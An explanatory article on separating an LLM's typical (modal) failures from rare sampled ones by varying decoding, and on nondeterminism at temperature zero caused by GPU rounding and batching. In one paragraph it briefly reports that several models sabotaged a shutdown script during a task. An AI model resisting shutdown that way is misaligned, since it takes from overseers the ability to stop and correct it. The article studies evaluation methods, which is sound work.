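# Telling distributional failures from sampling noise in language models by changing how they decode

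## What does it mean for a failure to be typical of a model or a rare draw?

A large language model reads a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots and AI agents write their answers by repeatedly drawing from these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a good answer once and a bad one the next time, even though the model hasn't changed. A bad answer may be one the model usually gives, or an unlikely one that happened to come up. To investigate which, evaluators, the people who test models, change the decoding method, which is how the probabilities are turned into text. They can take the likeliest piece at every step, turn the randomness up or down, or draw many answers and count the bad ones, but these tests measure different things and each can mislead.

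### From tokens to answers

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At every step, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This produces the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, then the network computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

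The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule: multiply the probability of each token, given everything before it.

P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. An answer of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even when nothing about it is unusual.

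### What the decoding settings do

The network outputs only a probability distribution over the next token, so a separate procedure has to choose the token. Aboulalaâ pictures this choice as throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, each with a length equal to its token's probability. The chosen token is the one whose segment the dart hits. Decoding settings change the segments before the throw.

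Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step instead of sampling. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they become about 47%, 33% and 19%. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution and temperatures above 1 flatten it, but every token keeps some probability at any temperature above zero.

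Top-p removes tokens by keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p, and the model samples from that set. In the example in Google Cloud's *content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. Aboulalaâ illustrates the purpose with a case where implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A 500-token answer will then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

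A model therefore has no single distribution over answers. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying language models, includes the decoding settings in its definition of the distribution under study. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, finding a good temperature typically takes ad hoc experiments for each application. Some models don't let developers choose these settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and top-p, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message from a GPT-5 model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. Evaluators can still sample such models many times, but they cannot request a greedy run.

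### The probability of a behaviour

Few people care about the chance of one exact string. They want to know how often a model refuses, invents a fact or gives dangerous advice, and countless different texts can do each of these. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, accordingly treat a behaviour as a set S of outputs, and its probability as the sum over that set:

p(S) = Σ p(y), over every output y in S

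The behaviour probability is thus the chance that one draw shows the behaviour, for a fixed model, prompt and decoding setting. A judge, which may be a simple rule or another model, determines which outputs belong to S.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the same quantity the elicitation probability, and point out that it gives an evaluator more information than a single answer can. One answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred, while its probability can lie anywhere between zero and one. To measure how widely this probability ranges, Xun and colleagues drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, at temperature 1 and with no top-p cut. They searched the responses for seven behaviours that a text pattern can detect, such as a profane word or a Chinese character. In 108 of the 140 pairs of prompt and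 behaviour, the behaviour appeared at least 500 times, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

In an invented example, a user asks how long to wait between doses of a common painkiller. At the decoding settings in use, 70% of the model's answers are correct, 25% give the same needlessly long interval, and 5% recommend a dose high enough to cause injury.

| Behaviour | Probability | Expected count in ten draws | Chance that ten draws never show it |
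|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interval | 70% | 7 | under 0.001% |
| Wrong interval | 25% | 2.5 | 6% |
| Harmful dose | 5% | 0.5 | 60% |

An evaluator who draws one answer will probably see a correct one and may well conclude that the model handles the question. If that answer contains the harmful dose, the evaluator learns that the model can give it, but almost nothing about how often it does. Ten draws give a better picture, but the most likely tally is eight correct, two wrong and none harmful, so most evaluators who stop at ten will miss the most serious problem. Greedy decoding produces a single text, which doesn't show how often each kind of answer occurs. That text could be correct, wrong or harmful, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and those tokens don't necessarily lead to the most likely behaviour.

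### Token, text and behaviour as "the mode"

In statistics, the mode is the most probable outcome. For a language model, that outcome can be a token, a text or a behaviour, and confusing the three leads to wrong diagnoses.

The modal token at a given step is the one that greedy decoding takes. A random draw seldom takes it every time. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each step, as in an example of Aboulalaâ's, a draw matches the greedy path for seven tokens with probability 0.45⁷, or about 0.0037, which is once in some 270 draws. (The paper prints 0.0023, the value for 0.42.)

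The modal text is the complete answer with the highest probability. Greedy decoding may fail to find it, since a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. The modal text can also be strange. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) explains this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but we should expect about 40 tails. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) gives a language model a short story to continue, about a girl named Sarah who gets a telescope. The most probable continuation was no text at all, with a probability of about 0.04%. "Sarah loved her new telescope" had about half that probability. But the modal text is not always degenerate. For another story, about a girl who wants a puppy, it was an ordinary sentence.

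The modal behaviour is the one whose outputs have the largest total probability. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) shows that the modal text, the single most probable output, may not exhibit that behaviour, because one bad text can be more probable than any one of many varied good texts. This would happen with the painkiller prompt if the correct answers came in 1,000 equally likely wordings, at 0.07% each, while the harmful answer always used the same sentence, at 5%. That sentence would be about 70 times as probable as any one correct wording, so a search for the most probable text could return dangerous advice from a model that answers correctly 70% of the time.

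The diagnosis of a failure concerns the modal behaviour, because this is what users meet most often, whatever the wording. Which behaviour is modal depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. If the evaluator splits the correct answers into three styles with probabilities of 24%, 23% and 23%, the wrong interval, at 25%, becomes the most probable behaviour even though the model has not changed. Evaluators should therefore fix the categories before they count.

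### Modal failures and tail failures

A distributional failure is an unwanted behaviour with enough probability to recur when someone samples the same prompt again. The wrong interval in the example qualifies, because it has a 68% chance of appearing at least once in four fresh draws. A modal failure is the strongest kind of distributional failure, where the unwanted behaviour is also the most probable one for the prompt. The wrong interval is not a modal failure, because correct answers are almost three times as common. A tail failure is an unwanted behaviour with a small but non-zero probability, like the harmful dose. The tail has no mathematically fixed boundary. At 5%, most people who try the prompt a few times won't see the harmful dose, but almost anyone who tries it a hundred times will, so an evaluator who describes a failure as being in the tail should state its probability.

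A rare answer comes from the same model as the common ones, and it still reaches users. If 1,000 people send the painkiller question, about 50 of them will get the dangerous advice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to far smaller probabilities. If a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it will produce one harmful output a day on average. In the paper's tests, some queries produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 samples or more, many more than most evaluations draw.

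### Two things people call sampling noise

Sampling noise is variation between draws from one unchanged distribution. People use the phrase for both improbable outputs and inaccurate measurements. Suppose a model recommends a harmful dose in 5% of its answers. A user who receives one of those answers has seen an improbable output. An evaluator who draws ten answers, finds none harmful and records a 0% failure rate has made an inaccurate measurement. Drawing more answers would bring the evaluator's estimate closer to 5%, but it would not change the 5% chance that an answer gives the user a harmful dose.

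The measurement error can be large. If 5% of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, ten draws will give a measured rate of 0% about 60% of the time, 10% about 32% of the time and 20% about 7% of the time. They can never give exactly 5%, since ten draws only produce multiples of 10%. Confidence intervals express how far off a measured rate may be. For very rare behaviours, the measured rate is nearly always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that n samples are no use for estimating probabilities far below 1/n, and cannot distinguish one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰. The paper samples different prompts rather than repeated answers to one prompt, but the arithmetic is the same.

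Benchmarks, which score a model on many questions at once, bring in a further source of chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test. The two add up:

total variance = variance of the per-question averages + average of the per-question variances

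An overall score doesn't show how a model's failures split between modal and non-modal, which matters for diagnosis. A model that scores 70% might always answer the same 70% of questions correctly and always fail the rest, so every failure is modal. Or it might answer each question correctly in 70% of draws, so no failure is modal. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 either way, but it lies entirely between questions in the first case and entirely between answers to the same question in the second. Only repeated draws on each question can show which case holds.

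Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, raise the same objection to tests that report a model's overall rate of misaligned answers, because the same rate could come from a stable trait or from a model that switches between incompatible answers. They sent each of 175 short, clear questions to each model 20 times. The 16 commercial models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, took the same position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 described itself the same way every time.

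Wang points out that reducing noise by lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote changes the expected score, while averaging over many answers or fixing the random seed does not. An evaluator who lowers the temperature therefore measures a different distribution from the one users sample.

### Why the difference decides the remedy

Sampling again rarely fixes a modal failure, since the next answer will probably fail too. The fix is usually to change the model or the prompt. Graham and colleagues describe a case in which the problem lay in the prompt. Several models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down during a task, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Other researchers later found that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

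An intermittent error, one that appears in some draws for a prompt and not in others, may be easier to fix. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided the errors of fixed models into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). It reported that resampling often fixes inconsistent failures and that combining several answers reduces the inconsistent part of the error. In the painkiller example, a single draw is correct 70% of the time, but a majority of 11 draws is correct about 92% of the time. If 70% of draws gave the wrong interval instead, the vote would return the wrong interval about 92% of the time. Voting favours the most common answer, whether or not it is correct, and it keeps the harmful dose from the user only if the system withholds every answer until the vote is complete.

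Researchers disagree about which kind of failure will dominate as models improve. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest ones the share of error due to inconsistency stayed level or grew. Graham and colleagues dispute this measure, writing that it sometimes gives results opposite to standard intuition and that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data. The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Hägele and colleagues measured a share of the error, which can rise while the error itself falls. Graham and colleagues counted contradictions on questions they had chosen so that a sensible respondent would have no reason to waver.

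## Does greedy decoding show the model's most likely behaviour?

Greedy decoding often shows the model's most likely behaviour, but an evaluator can't tell from the greedy answer alone whether it has. Every token in that answer has a nonzero probability, so if the answer contains a failure, random sampling could produce the same failure. But sampling might produce a different behaviour more often.

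Suppose the first token of a model's answer determines whether it complies with a request or refuses. "Sure" has a probability of 0.40 and leads to compliance, while "Sorry" has 0.35 and "Unfortunately" has 0.25, and both lead to refusal. Greedy decoding picks "Sure" because the probability of refusal is split between two tokens, so the model complies, even though 60% of sampled answers are refusals. This can also mislead someone who compares two versions of a model. If further training moved all the refusals to "Sorry", that token would have a probability of 0.60 and the greedy answer would change to a refusal, although the model would refuse exactly as often as before under sampling.

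Greedy decoding can show a minority behaviour even when each token it picks has more than half the probability. Suppose "Sure" has probability 0.60 as the first token, and every other opening leads to refusal. After "Sure", the model complies with probability 0.55 and refuses with probability 0.45. Greedy decoding takes the more likely option both times, so its answer complies. But the overall probability of compliance is only 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, so about two in three sampled answers refuse.

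Trauger and Tewari (2025) show in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* that, if there are no ties, greedy decoding finds the most probable complete text exactly when each token of that text is the top-ranked token at its step. An evaluator can't check this without already knowing the most probable text. They also prove that no algorithm can find that text for every possible model in a time that grows only polynomially with its length. When all tokens are about equally probable, a search has to go through nearly every sequence.

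Trauger and Tewari consider a different aim, imitating the model's distribution. They show that plain random sampling always achieves this, while a deterministic method such as greedy decoding fails unless the model has only one possible output. A model's refusal rate is a property of its distribution, so sampling is the natural way to measure it, and a greedy run can replace sampling only under certain conditions.

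### The most probable text can be untypical

A better search for the most probable text would not solve the problem, as machine translation researchers found. Their standard method was beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step instead of one and returns the most probable finished text it finds. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced it with an exact search. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so the search can drop any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one. They ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model.

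Exact search showed that the most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences. Greedy decoding never returned an empty translation, but it missed the most probable text for 73.6% of the sentences. Its translations still scored higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, at 29.3 compared with 2.1 for exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the problem was in the model itself, because it gave its highest probability to a useless output.

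Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that the most probable text is weak evidence about a distribution spread over a vast number of texts. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each input with no temperature change or cut-off. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples included the beam search output for 54.3% to 92.2% of inputs, depending on the language pair and direction. For Nepali and Sinhala, which had little training data, the figure fell to between 4.8% and 8.4% on test sentences from a different domain. So for most of those inputs, none of the 1,000 samples matched the beam search output that an evaluator would have inspected.

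The empty string was rare too. It was sampled at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of inputs in the test domains, and for those inputs it made up an average of 1.2 in every 1,000 samples. The samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually too short. An evaluator who looked only at beam search outputs would have concluded that the models underestimate length, when most of the error came from the decoding method.

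However, typical outputs are not necessarily good. On the English-to-German test set, a single random sample scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9. An evaluator who judged this model by its beam search output would overestimate the quality of the translations users get from plain sampling.

A useless text can be both rare and the most probable one for the same reason as the harmful sentence in the painkiller example: the good answers share their probability among many wordings. *MAP's not dead yet* calculates how rare the bad text can be, even for a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose a prompt has N good answers, all equally likely, and that a small share ε of the training examples has one of ten bad answers instead. Each bad answer then has probability ε/10, and each good one has (1 − ε)/N. A bad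 answer is the most probable text whenever

ε/10 > (1 − ε)/N

A short sentence might have 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad ones. A bad translation is then the most probable output only if the bad ones have more than a third of the total probability. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, and with 10 bad ones, a total share of just over 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one training example in a trillion were bad and the model matched that rate, each bad abstract would be far more probable than any good one, yet sampling would produce a bad abstract only about once in a trillion draws.

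The same paper reports an exact search for the most probable answer to each of 1,000 instructions under LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023. That answer was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model with extra training in following instructions. The instructions for which the base model's most probable answer was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. The argument predicts this, because a good answer to such a question can be worded in only a few ways, so its probability is split less.

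The most probable text can also be much better than what users see. In another example from *MAP's not dead yet*, a model writes 100-word stories and misspells each word with probability 0.1. The correct spelling is always more likely, so greedy decoding and exact search both return a story without errors. Sampled stories have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance of misspelling all 100 words.) Making at least one spelling error is therefore a modal failure of this model, but greedy decoding would never reveal it.

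### Greedy scores against sampled scores

These examples raise the question of how far greedy and sampled results differ in ordinary tests. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared them on seven benchmarks. They sampled between 16 and 128 answers per question at temperature 1 with no top-p cut. The models are now old, but the comparison is unusually broad. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

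| Model and benchmark | Greedy score | Average sampled score | Gap between best and worst sampled run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 84.5 | 83.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

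Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on most tasks, and by a wide margin for the small models on programming. One unlikely token can break a program, and sampling at temperature 1 without truncation sometimes picks such tokens, so excluding the least likely tokens would probably have narrowed the gap. On AlpacaEval, sampling usually did better. The decoding method could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but trailed it by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

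One of the paper's cases shows that the greedy answer to a particular question can be atypical, which an overall score can't reveal. The problem asks how many of ten karate classes, bought for $60 in total, a boy can miss without the cost per class attended exceeding $10. The correct answer is four, since $60 covers six classes at $10. Qwen2-7B gave this answer with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding. However, in the greedy answer, the model calculated that each class cost $6 and then subtracted this 6 from the ten classes, so it reached the right number by faulty reasoning. A greedy test would record the question as solved, although the model usually answers it wrongly.

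The wrong answers varied, though. The paper prints 10, 1, 16 and 9. If the evaluator counts each final number as its own category, 4 might still be the most common answer at 11%. Whether greedy decoding found the mode here depends on how the evaluator categorises the answers.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and greedy decoding can fail badly over that length. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. Two of the models were versions of Qwen trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. At low temperature, the version with 1.5 billion parameters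 looped in 76% of its answers and the one with 32 billion in 37%. At higher temperatures, looping largely disappeared. An evaluator who ran the smaller model greedily would find a modal failure that users at the recommended settings rarely see.

One cause has the same structure as the example with "Sure" and "Sorry". Pipis and colleagues built a maze-like task in which a model moves from a starting point to a junction with five exits, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moved forward from the junction 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but the right exit is hard to identify. A model that can't tell the exits apart gives each of them a probability of 0.70/5 = 0.14. Going back, at 0.30, is then the most likely move, so under greedy decoding the model returns to the start every time it reaches the junction.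 With sampling, it would move forward 70% of the time. When they trained a small model on this task, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of greedy runs, while choosing an exit at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

In a second version, the training walks tried the five exits with equal probability and returned to the start only after a wrong one. The trained model gave the exits nearly equal probabilities but slightly favoured some, and it tended to favour the same ones from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding therefore kept choosing the same exits and solved 44.43% of the mazes, while sampling from the same model at the positive temperatures tested solved about 99%.

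The more a model repeats a passage, the more likely it is to repeat it again, so an early repetition caused by the decoding method can determine the rest of the answer.

Greedy loops are still evidence of a fault in the model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of greedy answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it learned from, looped in 4%. A perfect copy would have looped no more often than the original. Raising the temperature hid the fault but did not remove it. In a version of the first maze task whose training walks also explored wrong exits, the model at temperature 1 used 67.4 tokens on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The loops showed that the model gave too little probability to useful steps, but how often it looped under greedy decoding did not predict how often it would loop under sampling.

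Developers now steer users away from low temperatures for this reason. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that they usually recommend settings between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on complex reasoning. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's service ignores the temperature setting. A request for temperature zero therefore returns an ordinary sample without an error, and an evaluator could mistake it for a greedy answer. Google says that future models will reject such requests.

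### When a greedy run is good evidence

Where greedy decoding is available, it can score a model using far fewer answers. The sampled GSM8K scores above took 128 answers to each of 1,319 questions, almost 169,000 in all, while the greedy score took 1,319. Greedy decoding also avoids most of the variation between sampled runs, although two greedy runs can still differ for technical reasons. For Qwen2-7B on HumanEval, the best and worst sampled runs were 27.4 points apart, so a single sampled run would have been a poor basis for comparing models.

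Greedy decoding also finds the modal behaviour when one behaviour dominates every early choice. If the software reports token probabilities, an evaluator can check this with a lower bound:

P(behaviour) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × q

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the first k greedy tokens at users' decoding settings, and q is the probability that an answer with this opening shows the behaviour. The bound holds because other openings can only add to the behaviour's total probability. If the bound exceeds 0.5, the greedy behaviour is the most likely one. Suppose a refusal opens with three tokens that have probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, and 99% of the answers that start this way refuse. The model then refuses at least 89% of the time. In the example with "Sure" at 0.40, the bound is at most 0.40, so it can't show whether the greedy behaviour is the most likely one.

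The bound works best when the first few words determine the behaviour, as they often do in refusals. It is much weaker for the final answer to a long calculation. Even if every greedy token had a probability of 0.99, a sampled answer would match an entire 500-token greedy path less than 1% of the time. Most samples that leave the path may still reach the same answer, but a greedy run can't show whether they do.

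Greedy decoding can still show the most likely behaviour when the top token has a low probability, provided enough of the alternatives lead to the same behaviour. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.40, "Certainly" 0.35 and "Sorry" 0.25, the greedy answer complies and so do 75% of sampled answers. To check this, an evaluator can fix each of the most likely openings in turn, sample some continuations and add up the probabilities by behaviour. This only works if the evaluator can write the start of the model's answer. Google no longer allows this for the two Gemini models above, and LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1.

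Greedy decoding is also a fairly safe guide to the model's likely behaviour, on average, when answers are short and have few alternatives. On MMLU-Redux, GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6 with greedy decoding and 82.4 with sampling. If a product uses greedy decoding, its users get the greedy answer, even if sampling would rarely produce it.

In other cases, a greedy run is most useful alongside sampled ones, to check whether random token choice causes a failure. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) made this comparison on Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a text-to-speech model that loses count when the text repeats itself. For highly repetitive texts, the model got the count exactly right 8.3% of the time with sampling and 11.1% with greedy decoding. For control texts, the figure was 83.3% with both methods. Greedy decoding is prone to loops, so the speech might have reached the length limit and produced a false deficit,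 but the researchers found that this never happened. Random token choice therefore did not cause the failure. They tested only this model with greedy decoding, and they note that randomness could still explain the same failure in the others they studied.

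## Why can the same prompt give different answers at temperature zero?

On most servers, the same model and prompt can give different text even with greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. Computers round their sums, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A small difference in rounding can change which token has the highest score, and everything after that token may then change.

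### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store a model's values with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

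Every token score depends on a huge number of such sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why their order changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can do whole sums. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user who sends the same prompt twice can get slightly different scores.

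Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish, a common explanation for differing answers at temperature zero, plays no part in ordinary text generation. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. But when it computed one row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results differed.

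Other server decisions can also change the scores. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and may reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Vosti*).

These differences change the output only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Even the lead of six percentage points in the first run was a near-tie, because the model was running in BF16, a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. That lead corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two tokens' scores. For scores between 16 and 32, this is the smallest step BF16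 can represent, so a single rounding could erase it.

Once the runs pick different tokens, the model is continuing two different texts, so the answers can differ greatly even if the first difference was trivial.

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer. A seed fixes the random numbers used to sample tokens, and greedy decoding doesn't use any. With sampling, a fixed seed repeats the dart throws in Aboulalaâ's picture, but rounding slightly moves the boundaries between the segments, so a dart that lands near one can hit a different token. *CoRun* (2026) notes that outputs can differ even when users fix both the seed and the sampling settings.

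### A thousand greedy answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

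These counts show how often conditions on the server gave each token the higher score, but they are a poor guide to the model's probabilities. Rounding could change which token scored higher only if the two scores were close, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly have produced "New York City" much more often than 8 times in 1,000.

The company then replaced the relevant kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, standard software might split a sum over 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250, or into a different number of parts if the batch were different. The batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of 256, so it splits the same sum into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels,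 all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved attention kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42.

### Precision, hardware and long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the server, running four open models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They also compared BF16 with more precise formats, including the 32-bit FP32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The length figures are averages over the problems.

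| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Answer length, BF16 | Accuracy and length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 9,349 tokens | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 119 tokens | 0 |

The first figure, for greedy scores, is about as large as the standard deviation between single sampled runs could be on this test. That standard deviation is highest, at about 9.1 points, when a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, although its answers diverged on more than 90% of the problems. In FP32, they diverged on 2.2%.

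Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because their longer answers contain more places where a near-tie can occur, and because their top two tokens often have very similar probabilities. For the first model in the table, token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. The type of GPU also had a small effect.

Yuan and colleagues report that sampled scores also vary between set-ups. When they averaged 16 sampled answers per problem, the first model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. They attribute this largely to limited precision, but sampling noise alone would give a standard deviation of 1.8 points for a model with an 80% chance of solving each problem. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points in BF16 and was 0.7 in FP32, so higher precision did not make the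 score more stable. Rounding can change which answers are sampled without changing how often the model is right.

FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores most of the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. With LayerCast, outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of problems, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same output on different types of GPU. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that standard software chooses different kernels for each type, and that the chips' specialised multiplication units round in different, undocumented ways. Even LayerCast's numbers differed slightly across the three types they tested, though usually by too little to change a token. Their kernels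 avoid the specialised units and fix the order of addition. In their tests, the operations that used these kernels gave identical results on all three types.

### Background temperature

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose describing the remaining variation as a temperature. The background temperature is the setting at which a perfectly repeatable system would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero:

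T_bg = E[Tₙ(I)]

Here I stands for server conditions, such as load and hardware. Tₙ(I) is the temperature that would produce the same variation as those conditions, and E is the average over all conditions.

No perfectly repeatable system was available, so Messina and Scotta used small open models in a stable environment as references. They sampled each reference model 32 times per prompt at many known temperatures and recorded the share of answers with text identical to the most common one. They then sent the same prompts to the model under test 100 times at temperature zero and looked for the reference temperature with the most similar distribution of shares.

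The estimates were 0.075 for gpt-4.1-nano, 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and zero for claude-sonnet-4. The comparison with temperature makes sense because very low temperatures also affect the choice of token mainly when the top candidates are nearly tied. At a temperature of 0.075, tokens with probabilities of 51% and 49% are chosen roughly 63% and 37% of the time, while a token at 30% is chosen over one at 60% only about once in 10,000 draws.

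These background temperature estimates are rough. For gpt-4.1-nano, one reference model gave 0.05 and the other 0.10. The first estimate used 200 questions and the other three used only 30. All answers stopped at 32 tokens. Qwen3-235B's answers to the Feynman prompt first differed at token 103, so the same method would have given it a background temperature of zero on that prompt. The zero for claude-sonnet-4 therefore doesn't show that its longer answers are identical from run to run. The method also counts any change of wording as variation, so it can't measure how often the behaviour changes.

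### Deterministic modes in 2026

vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for running models on servers, now have optional deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as being in beta and lists the models developers have tested. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode also makes sampling repeatable, so that each seed always produces the same answer while different seeds produce different ones. An evaluator can draw 100 answers with 100 seeds and later recreate any of them.

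The modes don't always work. Qin and colleagues compared token scores bit by bit while changing the batch, how the prompt was divided and whether stored results were reused. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. SGLang's mode also passed with one attention kernel, but with another, the scores computed during generation matched those computed from the finished text in only 3 of 384 cases. With Gemma3-4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs produced mismatches in every type of test. However, a mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change a token.

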